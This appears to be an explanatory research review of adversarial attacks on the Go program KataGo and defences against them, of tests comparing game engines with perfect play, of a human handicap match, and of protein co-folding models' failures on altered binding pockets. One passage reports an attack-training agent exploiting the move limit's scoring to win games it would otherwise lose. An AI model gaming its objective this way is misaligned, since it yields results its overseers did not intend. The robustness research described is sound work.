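Training the adversary further made the attack work again. Wang and colleagues had already trained their adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues then continued that adversary's training against KataGo's networks of late 2023, switching to newer versions as the project released them. After another 1,098 GPU-days, it won 65% of games against the strongest network of December 2023, which by then had a year of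 ring training.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from this adversary, and from the gift adversary described below, to KataGo's training. The ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 adversary further, directly against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits with a larger, oblong ring. They stopped while its win rate was still rising, because training against a victim that searches for longer had come to require too much compute.

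| KataGo network | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

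The totals in the last column include every earlier adversary the final one descends from. The newest network in the table looks more vulnerable than the one before it, despite having more ring training. Tseng and colleagues think this is because the attack on the December network was worse. That attack had settled on one narrow shape that it built in nearly every game, and further training had trouble improving it. The later adversary also did better against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games to the earlier adversary's 27%, which supports their explanation.

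Tseng and colleagues report that retraining raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. The 8% appears to compare about 1,450 GPU-days of retraining with the 18,400 that KataGo's training used between its last network without ring positions and the May 2024 one. Nearly all of those 18,400 went into ordinary self-play. If a few tenths of a percent of the games were ring games, the defence itself took under 100 GPU-days, much less than the attack.

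### The gift attack

Ring training can't protect against a flaw unrelated to rings. To look for one, Tseng and colleagues started a new adversary from an early stage of the original adversary's training, before it had learned to build rings. They trained it against the December 2023 network, raising the network's search in steps from 4 visits to 512. The new adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, well above the number of visits this network needs to play at a superhuman level.

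The attack depends on Go's superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo can extend a lone stone into a pair that the adversary can capture. KataGo does so, and the adversary takes both stones. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the rule forbids this because it would recreate the board as it was before KataGo added its stone. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that the exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life, a severe loss for KataGo.

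KataGo had no reason to offer the stones. It had trained under superko rules, its network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and the exchange would not have helped it even without the rule. A person would connect the stones. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the flaw probably predates the network that Tseng and colleagues attacked.

The gift attack weakens more quickly than the ring attacks as KataGo searches more. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the same adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits against the May 2024 network. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game in which Pelrine, without a computer's help, beat the December 2023 network, which was playing without search. According to the website, the technique requires more precision as the victim searches more, and people find it hard to learn.

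### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was a planned version of the contest between Wu and the attackers. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended KataGo network of 2022 and the original ring adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the network against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved network.

During the defensive half of a round, 18% of the network's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The network trains on both players' moves in self-play but only on its own moves against the adversary, so self-play supplied about 90% of the training data. In earlier trials, the network often lost much of its general strength when self-play supplied 80% of the data or less, and it learned the defence more slowly at 95% or more.

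At 256 visits, the network soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and with at least 16 visits it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. It rarely won every game, though, and it remained easy to beat without search. Each new adversary could generally beat every earlier version of the network.

All nine adversaries captured rings, but the rings differed. One adversary put a small living group inside the ring, the next put a very large group there, and some later ones let KataGo invade their territory and close the ring itself. The last made a compact diamond of stones, which KataGo surrounded with a square. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo's network generalized less easily from one shape to the next.

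The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained against at most 512 visits. Training it and its predecessors took 26% as much compute as training the final network. The adversary had an unusual advantage because it descended from the adversaries that the defenders had built in every earlier round, which an outsider would not have.

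Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that had no access to the intermediate networks or adversaries. One started from the early version that came before rings, and learned to lead KataGo into a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them. An opponent normally can't cut it, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner joins the stones at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut a joint. KataGo joins the stones, which fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could instead have captured any of several adversary stones that were one move from capture.

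This adversary won 81% of games against the final network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the network. The other outside adversary, which started from the original ring attack, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended network. The nine rounds therefore gave real protection against new adversaries, provided the program had time to search.

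It is hard to know how long this protection would last. Both outside adversaries had stopped improving when their training ended, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary's results show that the final network has weaknesses at high visit counts that an attacker could find, and Tseng and colleagues don't conclude that the network is safe at those visit counts.

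The defence also reduced the program's ordinary strength. With 4,096 visits each, the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the final one, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues accepted this kind of loss because they prioritised robustness. The KataGo project, which aims for the strongest possible program, uses a far smaller share of adversarial games.

### Why a known attack is cheap to stop and a new one is not

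Over the nine rounds, training the network to defend took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Each round took between 8 and 85 GPU-days for the defence and between 238 and 1,195 for the attack.

A fixed attack is easy to train against because every game against it provides another example of the trick. The network is already strong at everything else, so it only has to correct one kind of misjudgement. The attacker starts with much less information. It can't read the solution from the victim's weights, and it may win almost no games for a long stretch. It also has to play against a victim that searches, and those games take more computing as the search deepens. In the bamboo-joint run, quadrupling the victim's visits took slightly more than four times the computing.

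Attack training also needed close supervision. The gift adversary learned to drag out games with repeated captures until they hit the training program's move limit. The program then scored the board as it stood, so the adversary could benefit from positions it would have lost had play continued. Counting these games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and only a penalty worse than the heaviest possible defeat eliminated them. In another run, Tseng and colleagues moved the adversary to a stronger victim too soon. It won 5% of games, and they had to restart it against a much weaker opponent.

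A defender can train only on attacks that someone has found, so the 18-to-1 ratio favours defenders less than it seems to. Whoever runs the arms race needs compute for both sides, and about 95% of it went on finding attacks. The middle rounds had too little compute to find good ones. Three of the adversaries performed poorly against their targets, and Tseng and colleagues doubt that the network learned much from defending against them.

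An outside attacker has an easier task than the defender because it needs to find only one variation that the defender hasn't covered. Adding the ninth adversary took about 1,000 GPU-days, and the variation it found beat a network that had learned to handle all eight previous ones. The network learned mostly about the particular rings it encountered, so the defender has to find the remaining ones individually. If the network had learned what makes a ring dangerous, as people do, each round would have covered many future attacks.

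Tseng and colleagues still think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust Go program, since it takes little training to counter each one once it is found. The main difficulty would then be finding attacks quickly enough. They suggest searching for failures in a relaxed form, for example by altering the network's internal activations instead of playing out whole games. Another option is to let the victim keep learning while the attacker trains against it, whereas their own attackers always faced a frozen copy.

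### What the defences did achieve

The defences increased the compute needed for a successful attack and often made attacks less reliable. None of the attacks on the defended KataGo networks won as often at 65,536 visits as the original adversary did against the undefended network at ten million. Tseng and colleagues found that the retrained ring adversary always built nearly the same inner shape, and they suspect that ring training had left the adversary fewer ways to win.

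Extra search helped against some attacks much more than others. As their visits rose, the defended programs overcame the gift and bamboo-joint adversaries fairly efficiently, compared with games against copies of themselves. Against the strongest ring adversaries, they needed more extra search than they would have needed to beat their own copies. A long thinking time would therefore have stopped the gift attack and the newcomers' ring attacks but not the best ring attacks, and operators could have learned which kind of attack they faced only after somebody had trained it.

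### Replacing the network

The third defence tested whether convolutions cause the error. A transformer lets each part of the board draw directly on every other part, so information doesn't have to pass from point to neighbouring point. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design made for images, which they applied to the board in squares of two points by two. They trained it from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days.

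The resulting program was weaker than a convolutional one given the same computation per move, but it was strong enough for the test. It won two of three games against Go professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran the project, describes it as playing like a professional at low visit counts and as superhuman at the higher counts in the attack.

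The original adversary had never played a transformer, but it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. Like its few wins against Leela Zero, that is more than expected from such a weak player. After about 410 GPU-days of fine-tuning, less than it took to train the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. It again used a ring, with small groups inside and little open space elsewhere. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 × 11 boards, smaller than any on which the original adversary could beat KataGo.

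Convolutions therefore can't be the only cause of the error. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, since a program that plays only against opponents with the same strength and habits may never explore rings.

Later work complicates that explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Of the arrangements first compared on a 9 × 9 board, the best repeated two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block. Arrangements with at least as many transformer blocks as convolutional ones did worse, probably because much of Go depends on local shapes.

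A full-board test compared a ten-block version of ResTNet with an ordinary ten-block convolutional network, both trained on a million games between strong human players. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring, taken from Wang and colleagues' published games. The adversary succeeded in 70% of its 720 games against the convolutional network and 24% of its 720 games against ResTNet.

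Both networks had learned from human games rather than self-play. The convolutional network still misjudged rings badly, so self-play isn't necessary for the error. Large rings are rare in both human and self-play games, which could explain why the error appears with either kind of training.

Ju and colleagues also measured how well the networks predicted which player would own the ring's stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Predicting 0, meaning undecided, for every stone would have given an error of 1. So the convolutional network was confidently wrong about rings, and ResTNet, although much better, was on average no more accurate than that baseline. Some of ResTNet's predictions were right, including one that Ju and colleagues show in detail, so others must have been badly wrong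 to produce that average.

ResTNet was also the stronger player, winning 61% of games against a set of early KataGo networks, compared with 54% for the convolutional network. Robustness to rings and ordinary strength improved together, unlike in the nine rounds. But the adversary in these tests had trained against KataGo, not ResTNet, and Ju and colleagues leave attacks designed for ResTNet to future research. Such attacks could be much more effective, since the same adversary's win rate against the vision transformer rose from 2.5% to 78% after retraining. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Ju and colleagues' games started with a ring already on the board.

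### Where KataGo stands now

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues targeted was from May 2024. That month, the KataGo project also released the first of a series of larger networks, which run more slowly but play better in the same total time. Tseng and colleagues left it out because running it would have required more engineering on their modified copy of KataGo.

KataGo has changed in several ways since then, according to its update log. In March 2026 the project published a strong network that an outside contributor had trained with a new optimiser, mostly on KataGo's public data. In April it added a larger one from the same group and began using it to generate self-play games. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support transformers, which the project describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Version 1.18 made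 them faster, and self-play began switching to them in late August. The strongest network with a reliable rating is now a transformer. In mid-September the project reported that a training problem was probably weakening the transformers and that it was testing fixes.

The log contains nothing about ring attacks, and nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on any of these newer networks. Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether they would withstand one. KataGo's transformers are far stronger than the one that Tseng and colleagues trained, and the project has much more experience with ring positions. ResTNet's results also suggest that a network that can connect distant points judges rings better. But the May 2024 network was also superhuman and had trained on rings for a long time, and it lost most of its games to a retrained adversary.

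A direct test looks feasible. The last stage of the attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network. Attacking the newer networks would probably take more compute and engineering work, because the larger ones take longer to run and the attackers would first have to adapt their software.

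## How far is superhuman play from perfect play?

Training an adversary takes hundreds or thousands of GPU-days and finds only the errors that an opponent can force. Researchers can find a strong program's mistakes in other ways that need less computation. In some small games, and in some chess and Go endings, a computer can work out the exact answer, so researchers can mark every move right or wrong. Elsewhere, they can check whether the program's answers agree with each other, or test it on positions whose results a person can prove. A match against a top human who gets a head start measures the size of the program's lead.

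### Small games with known answers

Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough to have an oracle, which is a solver or database that gives the provably correct answer for a position. They compared the agents' moves with the oracle's.

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a row wins. The solver searches each position to the end of the game. A move that wins immediately scores (43 − *m*)/2, rounded down, where *m* is the number of discs already on the board. Any other move scores the negative of the best score the opponent can then get. A positive score means a forced win, zero means a draw, and a higher positive score means a quicker win. Only moves with the best score count as correct, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary is an error.

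The plain agent matched the oracle on 78.5% of 2,165 moves in 60 games against itself, and every game contained at least one error. The first error usually came on the first or second move. In one game that Kong and colleagues print in full, the first player opened near the edge instead of in the centre, which turned a won game into a lost one.

An agent can choose the right move most of the time and still almost never play a perfect game. The games averaged 36 moves, and if each move were right 78.5% of the time independently of the others, about one game in 6,000 would contain no error. To play half its games perfectly, the agent would need to be right on about 98% of its moves.

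In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. The solver gives each position a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, not assigned to any position one move away. This means every position with a nonzero number has a move to a 0, but no position numbered 0 does. A player who can move to a 0 can therefore do so on every turn, whatever the opponent replies, until the opponent has only the poisoned square left.

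On square boards, the plain agent found a winning move on every winning turn of the games that Kong and colleagues print. The first player can win on these boards by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves from one to the other. The printed games follow this pattern. The strategy fails on 9×10 and 10×11 boards because the row and column would be unequal, and on those boards the agent's first move was wrong in all 60 games.

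Kong and colleagues also trained agents with an added term in the training objective that pushed the network's move probabilities towards the oracle's best moves. They left the search and the self-play unchanged.

| Game | Agent | Games without an error | Moves matching the oracle | Matches from random-start positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | oracle-trained | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
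| Chomp 9×10 | plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | oracle-trained | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | oracle-trained | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

The last row shows how a perfect record can hide errors. The oracle-trained agent played 60 games of 10×11 Chomp without a mistake, but when it started from positions produced by random moves, it chose a wrong move in six of 35. The perfect games contained only 793 decisions that the oracle could mark, all of them the first player's, because the second player was always in a position numbered 0, where every move loses. The second player's replies were also the agent's own. Kong and colleagues suggest that the agent became brittle on positions that perfect play may never reach. Some of those positions could not arise against a first player who never errs, but a different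 second player could still lead the game to positions the agent had seldom practised. With only 35 random-move positions tested, the true rate of correct moves on such positions could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%.

The agents were also small. Each Chomp agent trained on 7,000 games and each Connect Four agent on 14,000, compared with more than 106 million for KataGo. The results don't show the best this training method could do on these games.

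They do suggest how errors can survive self-play. In the plain agent's Connect Four games, the player to move was in a theoretically lost position 814 times, and won from 117 of them because the opponent missed the refutation. The network then trains on these results, so it learns that lost positions are good.

Much stronger programs have also fallen short of perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) cites work by Romein and Bal on Awari, a game of moving seeds between pits. Using a database of perfect play, Romein and Bal found that the top programs often chose wrong moves, though people had assumed they were almost perfect. Marvin chose a correct move in only 82% of cases and Softwari in 87%.

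### Chess endings worked out backwards from checkmate

Nobody has solved chess, but computers have solved endings with few pieces. For a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king, a program lists every possible position and marks as lost those in which the side to move is checkmated. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. The program repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the program has to solve the resulting sets first.

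The finished tables are called endgame tablebases. Chess Programming Wiki's *Endgame Tablebases* explains that a chess engine can look up positions in them during its search and get the definite outcome instead of an estimate. The free tables now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced that the chess site Lichess had put them online.

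In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to count the errors of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. They tested an intermediate and a strong version on endings with three and four pieces, with and without search. More training and deeper search both greatly increased the number of optimal moves. But in some positions the network alone ranked the right move first, and adding a short search made the engine choose a wrong one. A short search averages only a few of the network's estimates for each move, so one bad estimate can outweigh a good first choice.

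Haque's 2021 thesis of the same name added five-piece endings. Husna and Müller report that some of them were far too difficult for the strongest Leela network, even with a deep search. These endings have only a few of the 32 pieces that start a game, and chess players have studied some of them for centuries.

Müller's group later compared Leela with Stockfish, which uses a different search method and a different kind of network to evaluate positions. They weighted each mistake by how much it gave away, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). They focused on lopsided endings where Black has an extra pawn and White has a stronger piece, because errors are more common there.

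An engine that can consult the tablebases won't make these mistakes in a real game. The tests are more useful as a sample of how the engine judges positions using only its network and search. It normally has to do this when more than seven pieces are on the board, and nobody can check its moves against perfect play in those positions.

### KataGo against an exact endgame solver

Husna and Müller ran a comparable test on KataGo. Near the end of a Go game, safe stones often divide the board into areas that no longer affect each other. Their solver finds the safe stones, works out the value of each remaining area, and compares moves by how much each improves its area. If one move is at least as good as all the others, the solver can play it without looking further ahead. Otherwise it searches among the best candidates.

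The hardest test was a set of 22 problems from *Mathematical Go*, a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network chose a winning move in 58% of these problems without search and 74% with 100 visits. On 126 easier positions reached through perfect play in nine of the problems, the rates were 94% and 98%. Husna and Müller then had KataGo play the solver from the easier positions. With 500 visits per move, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of these games.

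KataGo's success rate first improved and then got worse as its search limit was raised to 102,400 visits. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo ended up using nearly all its visits on a losing move, and its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move. In another, it settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one as the search continued. It gave the winning and losing moves similarly high win estimates, so more visits could not reliably separate them.

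Many of the mistakes came in long corridors of nearly equal value, where KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less. Each error loses very little, but any margin wins the game, so losing half a point can turn a win into a loss. The problems are composed and unusually difficult, so KataGo's failure rate on them is weak evidence of how often it makes such errors in ordinary games.

### Checking a program's answers against each other

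Most chess and Go positions have no oracle to give their true value, but a researcher can still catch some errors by giving a program two positions that must have the same value and comparing its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, called metamorphic testing, as a way to test programs whose individual answers are hard to verify. If the program answers v₁ and v₂, at least one answer is wrong by |v₁ − v₂|/2 or more, whatever their true value is.

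Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied four such checks to Leela and Stockfish in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). The value shouldn't change when a player makes the only legal move. Rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change it either, as long as there are no pawns (which move in only one direction) and neither side can castle. Swapping the colours of all the pieces, along with the player to move, should leave each player's prospects unchanged. And the value should hardly change after the engine's recommended move. Both engines violated all four checks.

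To compare the engines fairly, the researchers let Stockfish search about 81,000 positions per move, enough to match Leela's strength at 400, and confirmed the match over at least 1,000 games. The sizes of the inconsistencies still aren't directly comparable, because Leela gives a score of exactly −1 or 1 only when it finds a forced checkmate, and Stockfish's different way of scoring inflates its differences.

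Some of these inconsistencies come from short searches. Hu and colleagues describe tests by Méndez and others on more than 40,000 positions, in which Stockfish deviated from every relation tested. Martin and others reproduced this result at the original search depth of 10 half-moves (single turns by one player). With deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish was much more consistent, and each position had a depth beyond which the differences disappeared. A chess engine is therefore more prone to such errors when it searches for a fraction of a second than when it searches for a minute.

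Hu and colleagues ran their own experiments on six language models, none of them built to play chess. They asked each model to evaluate 500 pairs of positions, each consisting of a pawnless position and the same position rotated by 180 degrees. They used only pairs that Stockfish rated within 80 centipawns of each other at depth 10. Each model's two evaluations were within 300 centipawns (three pawns) of each other on at most 10.6% of the pairs.

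Passing a consistency check doesn't show that an answer is right. A program that rated every position as equal would pass all of these checks. A mirrored ring in Go is still a ring, so an engine that misjudges rings could give both versions the same wrong value. Checks catch more errors when the two positions differ in something that tends to confuse the program. Lan and colleagues used meaningless stones for this, and Wang and colleagues compared rings with broken rings.

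### Positions that mislead a chess engine

Chess composers have long built positions in which the obvious assessment is wrong. In one of them, Plaskett's puzzle, White can force checkmate in 30 half-moves. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that, at a search depth of 30, Stockfish 14 evaluated Black as ahead by the equivalent of 2.84 pawns. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the engine did not find the winning move until it reached a nominal depth of 37. The depth is nominal because Stockfish cuts short the lines that look unpromising, and the winning line is one of those. The engine dates from 2021, and later versions may well find the mate sooner.

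More search eventually solves Plaskett's puzzle because there is a checkmate to find. Search has more trouble with a fortress, a position in which the weaker side is safe because the stronger side cannot break in. Every line the engine examines ends with the stronger side still far ahead on pieces, and the draw becomes official only when a position repeats or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The stronger side has enough spare moves to avoid repeating a position for those 100 half-moves, which is much further than the engine searched in Plaskett's puzzle.

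The Penrose position, which the mathematician Roger Penrose's institute publicised in 2017, is an extreme example. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, three bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, pawn 1), Black is 29 points ahead.

But White can't lose. Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns are all blocked in, so only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares, and a bishop can never move to a square of the other colour. White's king and pawns are all on light squares. As long as the king moves only diagonally, it stays on light squares, and the bishops can never check it or capture anything. White would free Black's pieces by capturing a rook, but doesn't need to.

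A person can work through this argument in a few minutes, and it holds for games of any length. A search covers only the moves within its depth, and an engine that evaluates the final positions mainly by material will report a huge advantage for Black at every depth it can reach. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, which could in principle learn to recognise a blocked position without search, but its training would have to include enough of them.

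A wrong evaluation doesn't always produce a wrong move. An engine playing White here would probably still hold the draw, because capturing a rook frees Black's queen and leads to a visible disaster, while moving the king does not. The misjudgement is more likely to change the result earlier in a game, when the engine has the stronger side and enters a fortress instead of a winning line.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

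None of these tests measures how much stronger a program is than the best human. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three two-stone handicap games against KataGo in Seoul. He placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo got only half a point of compensation, which gave him a head start worth about 18 points.

Shin had told reporters that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", Son reported in *Korea JoongAng Daily*. Shin thought three stones would give him the advantage, so he asked for two. He had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones, according to the International Business Times article *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have counted a single win as a success, and some analysts thought a human might need as many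 as six stones.

KataGo won the first game. Its second move was an unusual approach to a corner stone. Shin later judged the move to be about a one-point mistake, but it took him out of a month's preparation, and he never recovered. He resigned when he was 28.8 points behind.

In the second game, Shin played a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He then won a fight in the centre and went on to win the game by 4.5 points, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

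KataGo started 18.5 points behind and gained about 47 points in the first game, 14 in the second and 7 in the third, so Shin won two of the three. This suggests that the gap between the best human and KataGo is nearer to two stones than to six. Three games are too few to show much more, since on the score alone Shin's true chance of winning each game could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. He said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

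Other evidence also suggests that Shin did better than a typical two-stone game would predict. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse said that the program FineArt gives professionals two stones in casual games on a Chinese server and wins about 90% of the time, or slightly less against the very best. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, he would have won at least two of the three about 3% of the time. At 15%, he would have done so about 6% of the time.

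The conditions probably helped Shin. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, in which it could reportedly examine 26,000 variations. In the casual games against FineArt, each player gets about a minute per move. KataGo was also not allowed to think during Shin's turns, and Morse said that its handicap mode was switched off. *KataGo new run*, by David Wu (lightvector), explains how that mode is trained. In some self-play games, a KataGo with a lot of search plays one with less search and a head start, and the network's input includes which side it is playing. The side with more search learns that aggressive play works well. Without this mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself. Shin noticed that it took no desperate risks even when it was behind.

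Morse said that the ring weakness was "not at all" part of how Shin won. He also thought that ring training had made the attack useless against KataGo, but the training did not stop the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues retrained. Shin did use his knowledge of KataGo in the second game. Morse explained that KataGo could not account for Shin having memorised the long corner sequence, so it overestimated how much trouble the sequence would cause him. Shin's moves in the sequence were good against any opponent, though, so this was ordinary preparation and not an exploit.

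A real exploit gives a much larger advantage. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win two games out of three, whereas Pelrine's ring attack worked against a KataGo-based program even after he gave it nine stones, as *Human games* shows.

KataGo switched to transformers after the match, so it is probably stronger now. Morse said that the sponsors hope to hold a match every year, and that next year KataGo may be allowed to think on its opponent's time and use its handicap mode.

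Morse also estimated how far KataGo is from perfect play. He was fairly confident that a perfect player would beat it by no more than one stone, or about 14 points, and would be surprised if the margin were more than about seven points. He based this on how close the games are when KataGo plays itself or other top programs. Close games are weaker evidence than they seem, because two programs that misjudge the same position won't exploit each other's mistake. Morse also assumed a perfect player with no information about KataGo's weaknesses. An opponent with that information can win by far more, as the ring adversary did.

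## How do protein structure predictors fail on altered inputs?

Researchers can test structure predictors with paired inputs, as they do chess engines. They can also alter an input so that the right answer has to change, for example by removing the part of a protein that holds a drug in place and checking whether the program still puts the drug there. Standard benchmarks leave out such cases because they consist of structures that laboratories have solved, and a drug that doesn't bind a protein forms no bound structure to solve.

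On the PoseBusters benchmark, AlphaFold 3, a co-folding model, places about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their true position without being told where on the protein they bind, compared with 38% for DiffDock, the best earlier program. When AlphaFold 3 is given the binding site, it scores over 93%, compared with about 60% for AutoDock Vina, which uses physics-based energy formulas to fit a ligand into a given site. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, cite these figures and ask whether co-folding models have learned why ligands bind or only where they usually do.

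### Taking a binding pocket apart

Masters and colleagues' main test case was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP's phosphate tail has a strong negative charge, and it is held in place by positively charged side chains in the pocket (the side chain is the part that differs from one amino acid to another). The researchers replaced all 11 residues with side chains within 3.5 Å of the ATP simultaneously, in three different ways.

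The first replacement was glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom, which leaves the pocket nearly bare. The second was phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-avoiding ring fills the pocket. For the third, they gave each residue a partner as unlike it as possible in polarity and volume, using a measure called the Miyata distance:

d = √((Δp/σ_p)² + (Δv/σ_v)²)

Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume between the two amino acids, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding difference. Leucine, which avoids water, became the negatively charged aspartate, and aspartate became tryptophan, which has a large side chain with rings.

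Masters and colleagues ran four co-folding models on the altered proteins: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. To check the predictions, they calculated the probability that the ligand is bound using funnel metadynamics, a simulation that computes the forces between atoms and adds an artificial push so that the ligand enters and leaves the pocket many times.

| Change | Simulated probability of binding | Where the models put the ligand |
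|---|---|---|
| CDK2 with ATP, unaltered | 61% | All four find the right position (0.2 Å off for AlphaFold 3, 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold) |
| Pocket changed to glycine | 42% | All four keep the same position, with small shifts |
| Pocket changed to phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 keep ATP entirely in the pocket; the other two stay biased towards it |
| Pocket changed to dissimilar residues | 0% | All four keep ATP in the original site |

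The glycine result is weak evidence of a failure. In the simulation, ATP still bound 42% of the time, because it kept several contacts with the protein's backbone and nothing blocked its way into the pocket. A model that places ATP in the pocket may therefore be right. The phenylalanine and dissimilar-residue results are much stronger evidence, since the simulated ATP never stayed bound. Several of the predicted structures also had overlapping atoms, which is wrong whether or not ATP binds.

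One objection is that a co-folding model can't report that a ligand doesn't bind, because it has to put the ligand somewhere. Similarly, *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (Lu and Huang, 2026) argues that structure predictors often train only on complexes that exist, so their confidence scores rate a position on the assumption that the two molecules bind. But the models could have put the ATP anywhere on the protein's surface, and they kept placing it in a pocket that no longer had room for it.

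CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have reproduced a structure they had trained on. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on MEK1, another enzyme, with an inhibitor that binds in its ATP site. That complex was in none of the training sets and had little similarity to anything in them. RoseTTAFold misplaced the inhibitor even in the unaltered protein. The other three models placed it correctly there, and put it in almost the same position after each of the three replacements. Memorizing one particular complex can't explain this result, but memorizing many similar pockets could, since structures with ATP are common in the training data.

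They then ran AlphaFold 3 on CASF-2016, a standard set of 285 protein–ligand complexes, and altered every binding site in the same three ways. Under each alteration, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly stayed in the same position. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands within 2 Å of the true position before the alterations and 42% to 52% afterwards. The share that stayed in place was about the same at other confidence levels. It also didn't depend on the protein's family, the number of similar training examples or the chemistry of the pocket, so a user has no obvious way to tell which predictions will fail.

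Masters and colleagues attribute the failure largely to the input. Besides the alignment, co-folding models often use known structures of related proteins as templates. The 11 replacements change less than 4% of CDK2, so a database search will very probably return the same relatives and templates as before. Almost all of the network's input is then consistent with a normal CDK2.

### Changing the ligand

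Changing the ligand doesn't change the protein's alignment, so it tests more directly whether a model responds to chemistry. Masters and colleagues started with glucose, which binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase mainly through hydrogen bonds from its alcohol groups. They capped these groups one at a time with methyl groups, which removes hydrogen bonds and adds bulk.

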